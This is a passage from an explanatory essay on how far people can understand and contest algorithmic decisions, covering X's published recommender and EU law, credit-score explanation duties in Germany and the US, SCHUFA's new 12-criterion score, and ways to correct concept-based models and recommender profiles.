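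The August release also helps separate the causes of the gaps. Bekavac and Mayer list three kinds of question that the 2025 code leaves open: how much verification counts, how Grok's labels affect moderation, and which behaviour the system rewards. Publishing the weights largely showed which behaviour the new system rewards, but not why Phoenix gives one post a 2% chance of a like and another 0.1%, or whether a checkmark affects the prediction. X released the code that trains Phoenix, with synthetic data for experiments, but a model trained on that data won't have learned whatever biases the real one learned from X's users.

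Published weights also go out of date. Mick, a user who reads every release with the help of an AI model, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight for "not interested" moved from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by early December. Mick also describes a new rule under which posts that Grok labels as fishing for replies earn no points for predicted replies. One of the switches for this rule isn't public, so Mick could not confirm that the rule was active. If it is, X has started adding hand-written rules again, but they depend on criteria that only Grok applies.

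Outsiders also need to know whether X runs the code it publishes. Musk promised in July to publish the entire codebase after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check that it matches the running system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Hutchinson notes in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (2026) that X's earlier offers of transparency fell short. The kind of cryptographic commitment Kroll and colleagues propose could provide similar assurance without full publication.

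### What European law asks for

X published its code voluntarily. The European Union's Digital Services Act imposes separate duties on recommenders, with the strictest ones for platforms that have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Bekavac and Mayer summarise the main ones:

- Article 27 requires platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language.
- Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks their services create, including harm to minors, elections and fundamental rights.
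- Article 38 requires them to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling.
- Article 40 lets regulators demand an explanation of a recommender's design and logic, and gives vetted researchers access to non-public data they need to study systemic risks.

Article 27 fits a scorecard better than it fits Phoenix. A lender could list the scorecard's features and say which carry the most points. X can truthfully write that its feed depends on the posts each user has liked, answered and shared, and can add the filters and the weights on predicted actions. But this description is the same for every user and doesn't explain why a particular post appeared. Some of X's choices would still be easy to describe. Bekavac and Mayer argue that, if the evergreen channels are active, the criteria for selecting those posts would plausibly count as main parameters.

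Researcher access is more promising because it does not depend on a system having named parameters. Researchers could ask for logs, stored labels or paired scores from the model. The Act doesn't mention source code, but its provision on vetted researchers doesn't exclude it. Such access would also complement studies of outputs. For example, Bekavac and Mayer cite a study by Twitter's own researchers in which the feed boosted mainstream right-wing politics more than left-wing politics in all but one of seven countries. A study like this can establish a skew, and internal evidence might then show whether it came from the choice of candidate posts, the ranking weights or paid verification.

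X's record on access is poor, however. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the company €120 million for three breaches. One was the checkmark's misleading design, and another, as eucrim reports, was failing to give researchers effective access to public data. None of the three concerned ranking. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission approved X's compliance plan in July 2026.

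The duties to assess and reduce risk apply whether or not anyone can read the model. The Commission relied on them in its preliminary findings against TikTok in November 2026. It objected that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of repeatedly showing people similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). The objection concerns the pattern of recommendations and TikTok's response to it, so the Commission did not need to name a faulty feature. TikTok can still contest the findings.

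### The Commission's investigation of X

Since December 2023, the European Commission has been investigating how X manages the risks of its recommender. It extended that investigation on 26 January 2026 (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). According to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*, the extension covers the effects of X's announced switch to a recommender based on Grok. The same day, the Commission opened a second investigation, into Grok's other functions on X, after people had used the chatbot to make sexualised images of real people, including children.

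Neither investigation appears to have produced a finding about X's recommender so far. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that European officials describe the TikTok case as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender, which implies that they had not yet challenged X's. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, was still awaiting the outcome of the Grok investigation on 3 December 2026. By then X had published three annual systemic risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none of them had assessed Grok.

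## Can a person contest a credit score?

Someone refused a loan, a flat or a phone contract because of a credit score usually wants to know whether the refusal was based on a mistake and, if not, what would change the decision. European and American law both require companies to answer at least part of this, and Germany's main credit bureau now publishes a score that people can add up themselves.

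### What European law requires

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and an Austrian court found that the bureau had not provided it. The Court of Justice of the European Union then ruled on the case (C-203/22) in February 2025, and its *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the ruling.

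The bureau must describe the procedure and principles it applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The court suggests that a company might instead explain how much the result would have changed with different data. A company worried about revealing trade secrets must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

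A lender with an unreadable model could still provide part of this by rerunning the model on altered data. Describing how the model used the data is harder. But a lender with a simple scorecard would also have to explain it, since a list of logistic regression weights would mean little to most applicants.

Credit bureaus and lenders can also blame each other for a refusal. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, describes how German banks used to refer people to the credit bureau SCHUFA, which replied that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

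German courts have disagreed about whether a credit bureau must explain a score. In 2014, the Federal Court of Justice treated the score formula and its weights as trade secrets (Blasek, 2025). In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (LG Bayreuth, 2025), a regional court ordered a bureau to explain how each item had entered the score and with what weight. But in January 2026, a Bamberg court held that merely creating or sending a score did not trigger the right to an explanation (Gesetze Bayern, 2026).

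The Federal Court of Justice resolved much of this on 21 October 2026. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case of a man who had received a table of the scores SCHUFA had supplied about him over the previous year. His estimated chance of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% for enquiries from the same bank, and SCHUFA did not explain why in its letter.

The court held that he had a right to an explanation only if a company had relied heavily on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with him. Proving this would be very difficult without access to the company's records, so an applicant only needs to show that SCHUFA sent a score and that a refusal or other adverse decision came at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this.

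Where the right applies, SCHUFA must explain how it rates each type of data and how it weights the types against each other. It must also address obvious questions, such as why the scores for one bank vary widely. It does not have to provide a complex formula or describe every step, and the GDPR does not entitle people to evidence that the scoring model is scientifically sound. The court sent the man's case back to the lower court, so it is not yet decided.

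Hubrig welcomes the presumption but objects that people can demand an explanation only after the score has harmed them. The objection is reasonable, because someone looking for a flat needs to find problems before a landlord checks the score. However, the GDPR also lets people request the data a company holds about them without waiting for a refusal, so they can look for wrong records early, even if they cannot learn how much each record affects the score.

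taz's *Schufa muss transparenter werden* (2026) notes that the ruling concerns SCHUFA's old score and the law as it then stood. A new German rule on scoring took effect on 20 November 2026. According to Schaaf (2026), in *Schufa*, it requires SCHUFA to disclose what influences its score most.

### American reasons for refusal

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses credit, the notice must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

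The official commentary on Regulation B explains how a lender with a scorecard can choose the reasons it gives an applicant. For each feature, the lender compares the applicant's points with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. The features with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. The commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

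These reasons can be very short. The commentary lets a lender write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short, or why it matters. But the lender must give its real reasons, even if the applicant cannot see how a feature relates to repaying a loan. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders that relied on a bureau's credit score to disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it.

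The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. Under Circular 2022-03, a lender may not use an algorithm that is too complex for the lender to give specific and accurate reasons. Under Circular 2023-03, a lender also may not just tick the nearest reason on a sample form if that reason is too vague. A lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop, for example, would probably have to say more than "purchasing history".

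The circulars are guidance, which the Bureau can withdraw. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act itself, so it would remain unless Congress changed the law, although regulators might enforce it less.

American law therefore requires less explanation than the European ruling, since a lender can name a feature without explaining how it used that feature. But an American applicant is entitled to reasons after any refusal of credit, while a German applicant has to connect the refusal to an automated score.

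### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

SCHUFA is a private company that holds data on more than 68 million people. For years it calculated more than 50 different scores, including six for particular industries. Consumers who asked for their score saw a weighted average called the basic score. SCHUFA's chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, conceded in heise's *NextGen Scoring* that this average played no real role in lenders' decisions.

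On 17 March 2026, SCHUFA launched a credit score based on 12 criteria, as Huertas describes in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. It replaces a method that drew on about 250 data points. SCHUFA assigns points for each criterion and adds them up to give a score between 100 and 999. Consumers can see the score and its parts in a free online account.

SCHUFA's scoring criteria include past payment defaults, the age of the oldest bank account and credit card, time at the current address, recent applications for accounts and cards, and current loans, according to Expatica. SCHUFA says the criteria do not include age, origin, sex or name (Biallo, 2026).

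The company had used logistic regression before and kept it, so the formula was never a neural network. What made the old scores hard to explain was largely the number of features and the interactions between them. With an interaction, the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. For example, let *x*₁ be 1 if someone has just taken out a credit card and 0 if not, and let *x*₂ be the number of cards they already had:

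log-odds of repayment = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + *b*₁₂*x*₁*x*₂

The new card changes the log-odds by *b*₁ + *b*₁₂*x*₂, where *x*₂ is the number of other cards the person has. If *b*₁ is −0.1 and *b*₁₂ is −0.2, the card lowers the log-odds by 0.1 for someone with no other cards and by 0.7 for someone with three. Without the *b*₁₂*x*₂ term, it lowers them by 0.1 for everyone.

Andre Muhle, who worked on the new score, told heise that taking out a new card used to affect six factors. When asked how a new contract would affect a score, SCHUFA could say only that it depended on the individual case. The developers therefore removed interactions as far as possible and cut the number of factors a new card affects to two or three.

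They also preferred risk curves that never change direction. Almost 90% of consumers had taken out no loan in the previous year, and their risk was below average. From there the curve rises with each additional loan, so another loan can never improve the score. A curve that rose and then fell could imply that someone with two recent loans should take out a third. Some dips are caused by small samples, like the one above age 100 in the pneumonia model. If a dip is real, smoothing it away makes the score slightly less accurate.

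The developers were unusually open about losing accuracy to make the score easier to explain. The old industry scores relied on data from 2014, and Muhle said that newer data alone would have improved the score significantly. But the team also dropped variables that were hard to explain, such as the number of credit cards, which offset the gain. They expected the finished score to separate good and bad payers about as well as the old ones.

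According to Huertas, SCHUFA still describes the score as highly accurate and says that tests by its corporate customers confirmed this. But the new score could match one built on data from 2014 and still be less accurate than a complex score built on the newer data. Muhle's account implies that it is less accurate, although he gave no figures and the model was not yet final when he spoke.

According to the company's figures, 83% of consumers stayed in the same score class, 9% moved up and 8% moved down. If those shares hold for all 68 million people on file, more than five million moved down. Most of them fell from "excellent" to "good".

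### Which score the lender used

A published score helps a refused applicant only if the lender used it. SCHUFA says about 25% of its industry-score customers use the new score, including eight of the 100 largest. Huertas gives the same percentage for March 2026. SCHUFA expected about 50% of customers, and 25 of the largest 100, to use the new score by the end of 2026. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval to switch, and the old industry scores will remain available until the end of 2028.

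Other scores will continue after that. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) summarises an investigation by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, which found that SCHUFA had offered lenders a separate mortgage score since summer 2025. Lenders were requesting it about 300 times a week. Some large customers could buy additional information from a pool of 40 criteria. SCHUFA replied that it had never promised to offer only one score.

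IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026) points out that a bank has good reason to assess a €500,000 mortgage differently from a €5,000 loan, but objects that the mortgage score uses different features and weights, which consumers cannot see in the same way. This seems right, and it means a person could add up their 12 criteria correctly, find no error and still not know why the bank refused them a mortgage.

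### Complaints about the new score

The first published complaints came soon after the launch. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by Germany's federation of consumer organisations, the Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband (vzbv), analyses cases that its members' advice centres recorded between March and May 2026. The vzbv acknowledges that the report cannot show how common any problem is, because the advisers selected particularly striking cases.

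One man with more than €300,000 in accessible savings and no debts scored 695 and felt wronged. Others couldn't explain why their rating had dropped when SCHUFA changed systems, since they had not changed their behaviour. The points do not explain these drops well, because the old score had no points breakdown to compare them with. They also cover only the information SCHUFA has, and savings are not among the criteria Expatica lists.

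Other complaints concerned SCHUFA's replies. One man wrote in early April asking for information and a correction, and had no reply by 3 May. Another disputed SCHUFA's record of how long he had lived at his address. SCHUFA offered to correct it only if he paid for an official certificate of residence, and did not say where the wrong date had come from. He had found the kind of error that human-readable features are supposed to expose, but SCHUFA's procedure made it hard to correct.

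Some people understood the criteria but thought them unfair. They objected to losing points for moving house, switching banks to avoid fees or never having needed a credit card. One asked what his flat had to do with his finances. A 22-year-old complained that he was scored as a risk for circumstances that are normal at his age. Age is not a criterion, but SCHUFA awards the full 81 points for the oldest credit card only once a person has held it for 15 years, so a 22-year-old cannot get them.

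These people were disputing the choice of features, not a record or a calculation, and no certificate would have helped them. In Zytek and colleagues' terms, time at an address is readable and understandable, but these people did not find it meaningful as a measure of creditworthiness. The feature may still predict defaults. Readable criteria at least let people object, but a right to contest individual decisions gives them no obvious way to succeed.

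### The smallest change that would reverse a refusal

If the refusal was correct by the lender's own rules, the applicant needs recourse, meaning a change that would turn the refusal into an approval. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, treat this as an optimisation problem. If *x* is the applicant's current features, *a* is a set of changes and *t* is the pass mark, the task is to

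minimise cost(*a*), subject to score(*x* + *a*) ≥ *t* and *a* being possible for this applicant

With an additive score, much of this reduces to comparing points. Suppose an online shop requires 680 points and an applicant has 640. She recently settled a payment default, which gives her 100 points. Her only credit card is less than six months old and gives her none. She also has an instalment loan, and we can assume she gets 20 points for that criterion, where Expatica says people with no such loans can get 61. The other criteria give her the remaining 520.

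SCHUFA gives 264 points to someone with no recorded default. According to Huertas, a settled default is worth 135 points after one year and 152 after two. Only one criterion changes at a time in the table.

| Change | Points gained | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until one year after settling the default | 35 | 675 | Refused |
| Repay the instalment loan | 41 | 681 | Approved |
| Wait until two years after settling the default | 52 | 692 | Approved |
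| Keep the credit card until it is 15 years old | 81 | 721 | Approved |
| Prove that the default was someone else's | 164 | 804 | Approved |

Repaying the loan is the smallest change in points that would reverse the refusal, and probably the quickest if she has the money. The change in the last row would instead correct a wrong record. If the default wasn't hers, repaying the loan would still reverse the refusal, but the error would stay on her record.

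An American notice might draw her attention to something else. Suppose that people just above the pass mark average 250 points for defaults, 40 for the oldest card and 45 for instalment loans, so that she falls short by 150, 40 and 25 points. The lender would therefore list the default first, the card second and the loan last. All three reasons are true, but the loan is the only one she can do something about this month.

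In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) argue that advice based on features often assumes that changing a feature corresponds to a clear action. An applicant can't simply decide to have an older credit card, for example. A single action can also change several features. Waiting a year would make both the applicant's card and her default older, and the extra points might raise her score from 675 to 680.

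Choosing the "smallest" change also requires a common measure of effort. The applicant may find it easier to wait two years than to repay €3,000, while someone with savings would prefer to repay. The lender's training data shows how common each feature value is, but not how hard it is for a particular person to change. To give better advice, the lender would have to learn more about her life, which she might find intrusive.

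Barocas and colleagues also object that such advice considers only the decision at hand. Someone might stay in an expensive flat or turn down a job in another city to protect their score. Some people told the German advice centres that they felt forced to consider their score before changing providers or signing contracts. SCHUFA reduced one such effect by counting several applications for cards or accounts within 28 days as one, which it says lets people compare offers without repeated deductions.

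A lender that discloses only a few reasons for its decision can choose which ones the applicant sees. SCHUFA largely removes that choice by publishing the points behind its score, so an applicant can see all 12 criteria and plan how to raise her score. Her plan may still fail, because the lender could raise its minimum score or switch to another score before she completes it.

### What a lender using embeddings can say

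Consider a lender that converts each payment on a bank statement into an embedding and scores the average. If *eᵢ* is the embedding of payment *i*, *n* is the number of payments and *w* is a list of weights, then

score = *w* · (*e*₁ + … + *eₙ*)/*n* = (*w*·*e*₁ + … + *w*·*eₙ*)/*n*

The lender can calculate exactly what each payment contributes, even though it can't interpret the individual coordinates. Suppose an applicant has 100 payments whose values average 49, and the pass mark is 50. One payment to a shop has a value of −60. The other 99 add up to 4,960, an average of about 50.1. The lender could truthfully say that it would have approved the application if this payment had not been on the statement.

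An applicant who can see the original data can check whether a payment was theirs, so they can find a wrong record even if the model uses an embedding. A statement explaining how different data would have changed the result also does what the Court of Justice suggested.

But the applicant still doesn't know why the payment counted against them. The shop might sell something that people in financial trouble tend to buy, or its customers might live in a poorer district. The applicant can't tell whether a payment to a similar shop would have the same effect. They might avoid the shop for a year and then find that a retrained model rates it differently. With SCHUFA, people can see in advance how many points they will lose for a settled default, while a lender that uses embeddings may have to rerun its model for each new case.

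Most networks that process payments do more than average them, so the effect of one payment depends on the others. The lender could use Shapley values to divide the score among the payments, but these do not reliably indicate what would reverse the refusal. It could also rerun the model with payments removed, but the result might change only when a combination of twenty small purchases is removed. It should not search for the smallest change to the embedding that would reverse the refusal, because the result may be a list of numbers that no real bank statement could produce.

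The lender could also name its learned components, using labels such as "irregular income", to make its refusal letters read more naturally. The lender would have to test that each name described what the component responded to. Otherwise, it might give an applicant a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the refusal, which in the United States would breach its duty to state the real reasons. In Germany, the lender would probably also struggle to explain how it rates and weights different types of data, as the Federal Court of Justice requires of SCHUFA.

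## Can a fault be corrected once it is found?

A wrong value, a wrong decision and a faulty model each need a different repair. Only changing the model stops its mistakes from recurring for other people.

### Values, decisions and recurring faults

With named features, an organisation can fix a wrong value with a single edit once it accepts the evidence. For example, a lender changes the number of late payments from three to two and runs the scorecard again. People who dispute their credit records often find that getting the evidence accepted is the hard part.

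With an embedding, nobody knows what the right number would be, so there is nothing to type in. But the organisation can correct the data behind the embedding and compute it again. Take a simplified film recommender with one number per film and one per user. If the films' numbers stay fixed, the user's number *p* follows from that user's ratings:

*p* = Σ *rq* / (Σ *q*² + *λ*)

Here *q* is a film's number, *r* is how far the user's rating lies above or below average, and *λ* is the penalty on large numbers. Suppose a user's account contains ratings of +2, +1 and +3 for films with the numbers 2, 1 and −1, but a sibling gave the last rating. With *λ* = 1, *p* is 2/7, or about 0.29. Without the sibling's rating, *p* is 5/6, or about 0.83, and the predicted rating for a new film with the number 2 rises from 0.57 to 1.67 above average. The user can correct the embedding without being able to read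 it if the company shows them their ratings and lets them delete one.

Fixing a fault in either kind of system doesn't reverse the decisions already made. Someone still has to reopen the case, as Glenn Rodríguez found when nobody corrected his COMPAS score. Named features can help an applicant argue for a review, but they don't guarantee one.

The difference is larger for recurring faults. The pneumonia researchers could remove the asthma pattern from their logistic regression by changing one weight, whereas a network that uses embeddings may spread the same pattern over thousands of weights. Concept bottleneck models fall between these cases because they use a learned network to compute named intermediate values. Researchers have used them to test all three kinds of repair.

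### When people correct a concept model

Koh and colleagues found that interventions, which replace predicted concept values with corrected ones, made their models more accurate. However, a program made the corrections in that test, using the labels in the dataset, and no people took part. For the bird photographs this is a very generous test, because the labels describe the whole species, including parts that a particular photograph may not show.

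Most later studies also assume that the person correcting the system makes no mistakes. In *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2024) assume that people give the right value for any concept they can see. In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) go further and assume that the corrector knows the correct class. In their system, a language model describes each image and a second model classifies the description. To simulate human intervention, they added to each description the most important phrase for the correct class, which raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points on the classes that the system most often got wrong. This shows that the classifier responds to edits, but a person who already knew the correct class would not need the classifier.

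Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested interventions with people in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each judged ten photographs of skin conditions, with help from a model that predicted 22 concepts such as "plaque" and "scale". The model was right about 70% of these photographs. In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from one of two models. One model chose the best move in 98.9% of test cases, and the other in 81.3%.

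Seven of the 12 experts changed at least one concept, as did 23 of the 52 blackjack players who had the option. Only 14 of the experts' 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis. In nearly half of the experts' changes and about two-thirds of the players', people moved a slider partway or moved the same one repeatedly, apparently to see what the model would do rather than simply to correct a concept.

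| | With interventions | Without interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' agreement with the model | 78.1% | 81.8% |
| Players' agreement with the model | 86.7% | 77.1% |
| Experts' accuracy | 78.6% | 78.0% |

The players therefore agreed with the model more often on moves where they had changed a concept, while the experts agreed slightly less often. Neither group became significantly more accurate. Furby and colleagues think that the experts who made no changes trusted the model too much, since they agreed with it 82% of the time although it was right only 70% of the time. This is possible, but experts probably changed concepts mainly when they already doubted the diagnosis, which would produce a similar difference in agreement. Among the players, changing concepts was associated with higher accuracy only for those who had the weaker model. Those with the stronger model followed its advice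 more closely without playing better, which Furby and colleagues also attribute to misplaced trust.

More worryingly for this kind of repair, people usually made the concept values more accurate without making the model's answers more accurate. In the expert study and with the stronger blackjack model, the answers tended to get worse. Furby and colleagues conclude that the models did not weigh the concepts as people do. Leakage could have the same effect, as in the grackle example. The groups were small, particularly the experts, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected. Still, the large gains from simulated correctors are a poor predictor of what a dermatologist would achieve.

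An intervention also repairs only one case. Steinmann and colleagues added a memory so that corrections could be reused on later images. When someone corrects an image, the system stores the correction with the network's embedding of that image, then automatically applies it to later images whose embeddings are close enough. With simulated corrections, the memory raised accuracy on altered bird photographs from 64.8% to 69.1%, while further training of the network raised it to 74.7%. On digits whose colours had misled the network, accuracy reached 74.9% with the memory and 88.1% with further training. The memory did better than further training on a third task, where the original training data had contained few nines.

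The memory is useful when retraining is too expensive, but it makes a named correction somewhat less clear. A person can read the instruction "set black wings to yes", but can't tell from the wording which future birds it will apply to, because the embedding determines that.

### Why deleting a bad concept is not enough

If a model identifies seabirds partly by the concept "beach", deleting that concept may not correct the fault. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, give two reasons. The remaining concepts may carry part of the same signal, so that the score for "sea" or "gull-like body" still rises when there is sand in the picture. The model may also have relied on beaches so heavily that it never learned to use the bird's beak, in which case deletion leaves it with very little to identify the bird by.

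Retraining on the same photographs doesn't correct the fault, because beaches and seabirds still appear together in them. After users removed the background concepts from one model and the researchers retrained it normally, its most important concepts included "water" for waterbirds and "bamboo" for landbirds.

Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, therefore changes the training data as well as the list of concepts:

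1. *Remove.* A person looks through the concepts and marks the ones the model should not use.
2. *Label.* The model scores every training image on the marked concepts, so that nobody has to label the backgrounds by hand.
3. *Reweight.* The program gives more weight to images that go against the pattern, such as a seabird on grass.
4. *Augment.* The program mixes pictures of unwanted concepts into images that fit the pattern, for instance by adding bamboo to a photograph of a seabird on water, and keeps the label "waterbird".
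5. *Retrain.* The model trains further on the altered and reweighted images.

The reweighting step relies on a neat trick. The program makes a second copy of the data in which it shuffles the bird labels, which breaks any link between bird and background. It then trains a classifier to estimate the probability *η* that a given combination of bird and background comes from the shuffled copy. The weight of an image is

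*u* = *η* / (1 − *η*)

Suppose there are 100 waterbirds, 95 on water and 5 on land, and 100 landbirds with the opposite split. Shuffling produces about 50 of each combination. For a waterbird on water, *η* is 50/(50 + 95), or about 0.34, and the weight is 50/95, or about 0.53. For a waterbird on land, *η* is 50/(50 + 5), or about 0.91, and the weight is 10. For each kind of bird, the 95 common images now count as 50 in total, as do the 5 rare ones, so the background no longer helps the model identify the bird.

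Six people used the method on two kinds of model. One bases its concepts on patches of training images and the other on short phrases. The table gives each model's accuracy on the group of images it handled worst.

| Model and dataset | Original | Concepts deleted | Deleted, then retrained normally | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches, Waterbirds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| Patches, MetaShift | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
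| Phrases, Waterbirds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Phrases, MetaShift | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

Deleting concepts slightly improved the patch model but clearly harmed the phrase model, which had far fewer other concepts to rely on. CBDebug improved worst-group accuracy in all four cases and raised average accuracy slightly. The largest gain is the least certain, because the 51.9% result had a standard deviation of 16 points across sessions. Reweighting without augmentation did slightly better, at 55.6%.

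In another test, a language model chose which concepts to remove. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst-performing group rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. On images of skin lesions, the AUC rose from 0.39, worse than guessing, to 0.58, still too low for medical use.

These datasets all contain a known bias, so the results don't show how often people would recognise an unfamiliar one. Named concepts helped with the repair because people could mark "beach" as the fault, and the model's own concept scores then identified the images to reweight. A developer with an ordinary network could use the same reweighting, but would first need someone to label the backgrounds or a probe to detect them.

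### Editing a recommender's profile

Recommenders are a more realistic test of correction because users are the best judges of their own interests. Mysore, Jasim and colleagues (2023), in *Editable User Profiles for Controllable Text Recommendations*, built a concept bottleneck model that recommends research papers. It takes 20 to 25 papers that reflect a user's interests and picks concepts such as "sentiment analysis" to describe them. It then assigns the sentences in those papers to the concepts and represents each concept by the average embedding of its sentences. Users edit their profiles by selecting or deselecting concepts by name. If a user deselects "sentiment analysis", the recommender ignores that concept's average embedding.

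In a test with twenty computer science researchers, about a quarter of the concepts in their initial profiles were wrong or redundant. On average, they deleted five concepts and added one. They then refined their recommendations, mostly by selecting or deselecting concepts. The papers they wanted appeared nearer the top of the list, and measures of ranking improved by 20% to 47%.

The same people used a recommender with no named concepts, in which they could only exclude papers from the set it started with. Excluding papers improved the recommendations by 18% to 40%, and the difference between the two systems was not statistically significant. A study of 20 people could easily miss a real advantage, and the concept system scored somewhat higher both before and after editing. But most of the benefit seems to have come from letting people correct the recommender's inputs at all. *A Survey of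 Controllable Learning* (2024) describes another such system, which lets users delete or modify their past interactions.

A readable profile is also no use if it has little effect on which items are recommended. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) examined a language model that predicts ratings from a written description of the user. The description accounted for about 48% of the variation in predicted ratings, but mainly by moving all of a user's ratings up or down together. Only 4% of the variation came from the match between a particular user and item, or 16% when the model also had descriptions of the items. Raising every predicted rating by half a star leaves the order of the recommendations unchanged, so someone could rewrite their profile and still see much the same list.

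### From feedback buttons to lists of topics

For years, most people could correct a commercial recommender only by pressing a button under something they disliked. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* (2022) tested YouTube's buttons with 22,722 volunteers. A browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. The researchers randomly assigned each volunteer to a group, which determined whether pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or none. They then counted how often YouTube recommended similar videos.

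| Feedback sent | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

*The 'You' in YouTube matters very little* reports YouTube's objection that the method ignored how its controls work. The objection has some force, since YouTube doesn't promise that blocking one channel will also block similar videos from others. It is less convincing for "Not interested", which many people would expect to affect more than a single video. In any case, a button press doesn't indicate whether the person objects to the topic, the presenter or the length of the video. The figures describe YouTube in 2022 and may no longer apply.

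A newer audit, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), found that feedback on TikTok can also wear off. Researchers ran pairs of accounts that had rejected a topic. One account in each pair kept rejecting it, while the other stopped and began watching every video on the topic that appeared. Among accounts that had rejected videos only by skipping them, cooking videos returned in all five runs and fitness videos in one. Even when accounts had pressed "Not interested", the researchers could bring back all three topics they tested. Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026) reports that the effects fade unless users keep giving the same feedback.

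The second account was watching the videos, so TikTok could reasonably have inferred that the account's owner had changed their mind. But a person trying to avoid videos about dieting may watch them when they appear and still want them gone. If a recommender treats "Not interested" as one more observation about behaviour, later viewing can outweigh it. To treat it as a standing instruction, the recommender would have to store it separately.

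Instagram's "Your Algorithm" shows users a list of topics that the system has inferred from their activity and lets them add or remove entries. According to Social Media Today, Instagram first tested the tool on Reels, its short videos, in October 2025. It extended the tool to its Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed in June. Threads, which Meta also owns, introduced a similar tool in June, but requests there last only one, three or seven days (Сизов, *Наступний крок еволюції соціальних мереж*, 2026). Instagram users can also ask only for what the company allows. For example, they can't request more posts from the accounts they follow, according to the headline of Bell's *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (2026).

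*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta built the system and reports the most detailed tests so far. A language model proposes interests from a user's recent activity, and the system looks for viewing events that support each one. If the user adds or removes an interest, the system stores the change separately from its own inferences and gives it precedence until the user changes it again. For an added topic, the system then searches for relevant videos, raises their scores and reserves a few places for them near the top of the feed. The underlying recommender does not need retraining.

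In a survey, 393 users rated as accurate about 88.5% of the interests they were shown. The most common reason for rejecting an interest, given in 41% of cases, was that they had watched the content without being personally interested in it. This would be hard for a recommender to detect from viewing alone.

On the day people added interests, Instagram showed them a matching video for an average of 79.6% of those interests. When Meta randomly assigned users to versions without the special treatment, that share fell by 33.5 percentage points, which suggests that nearly half of the new interests would have received a match anyway. People liked the matching videos more often than other recommendations (11.6% against 9.9%), but they also skipped them slightly more often and spent 10% less time on each.

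The evidence on removal is weaker. Meta tested an additional penalty on videos similar to topics that users had removed, and those topics reappeared on the same day 11.8% less often than with the existing filter alone. Guo and colleagues don't report how often removed topics reappear overall, which is what someone trying to avoid a topic would most want to know.

The list also describes only part of what the recommender has learned. The system could link just 54.4% of the events in users' histories to an interest it had retained, and users see only some of those interests. A person can therefore correct every topic on the list and still receive recommendations based on patterns missing from it. All these results come from Meta's staff. An outside trial, *Curating your Feed* (2026), will teach Instagram users to curate their feeds, but is due to run until the end of 2027.

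### Repairing the embedding itself

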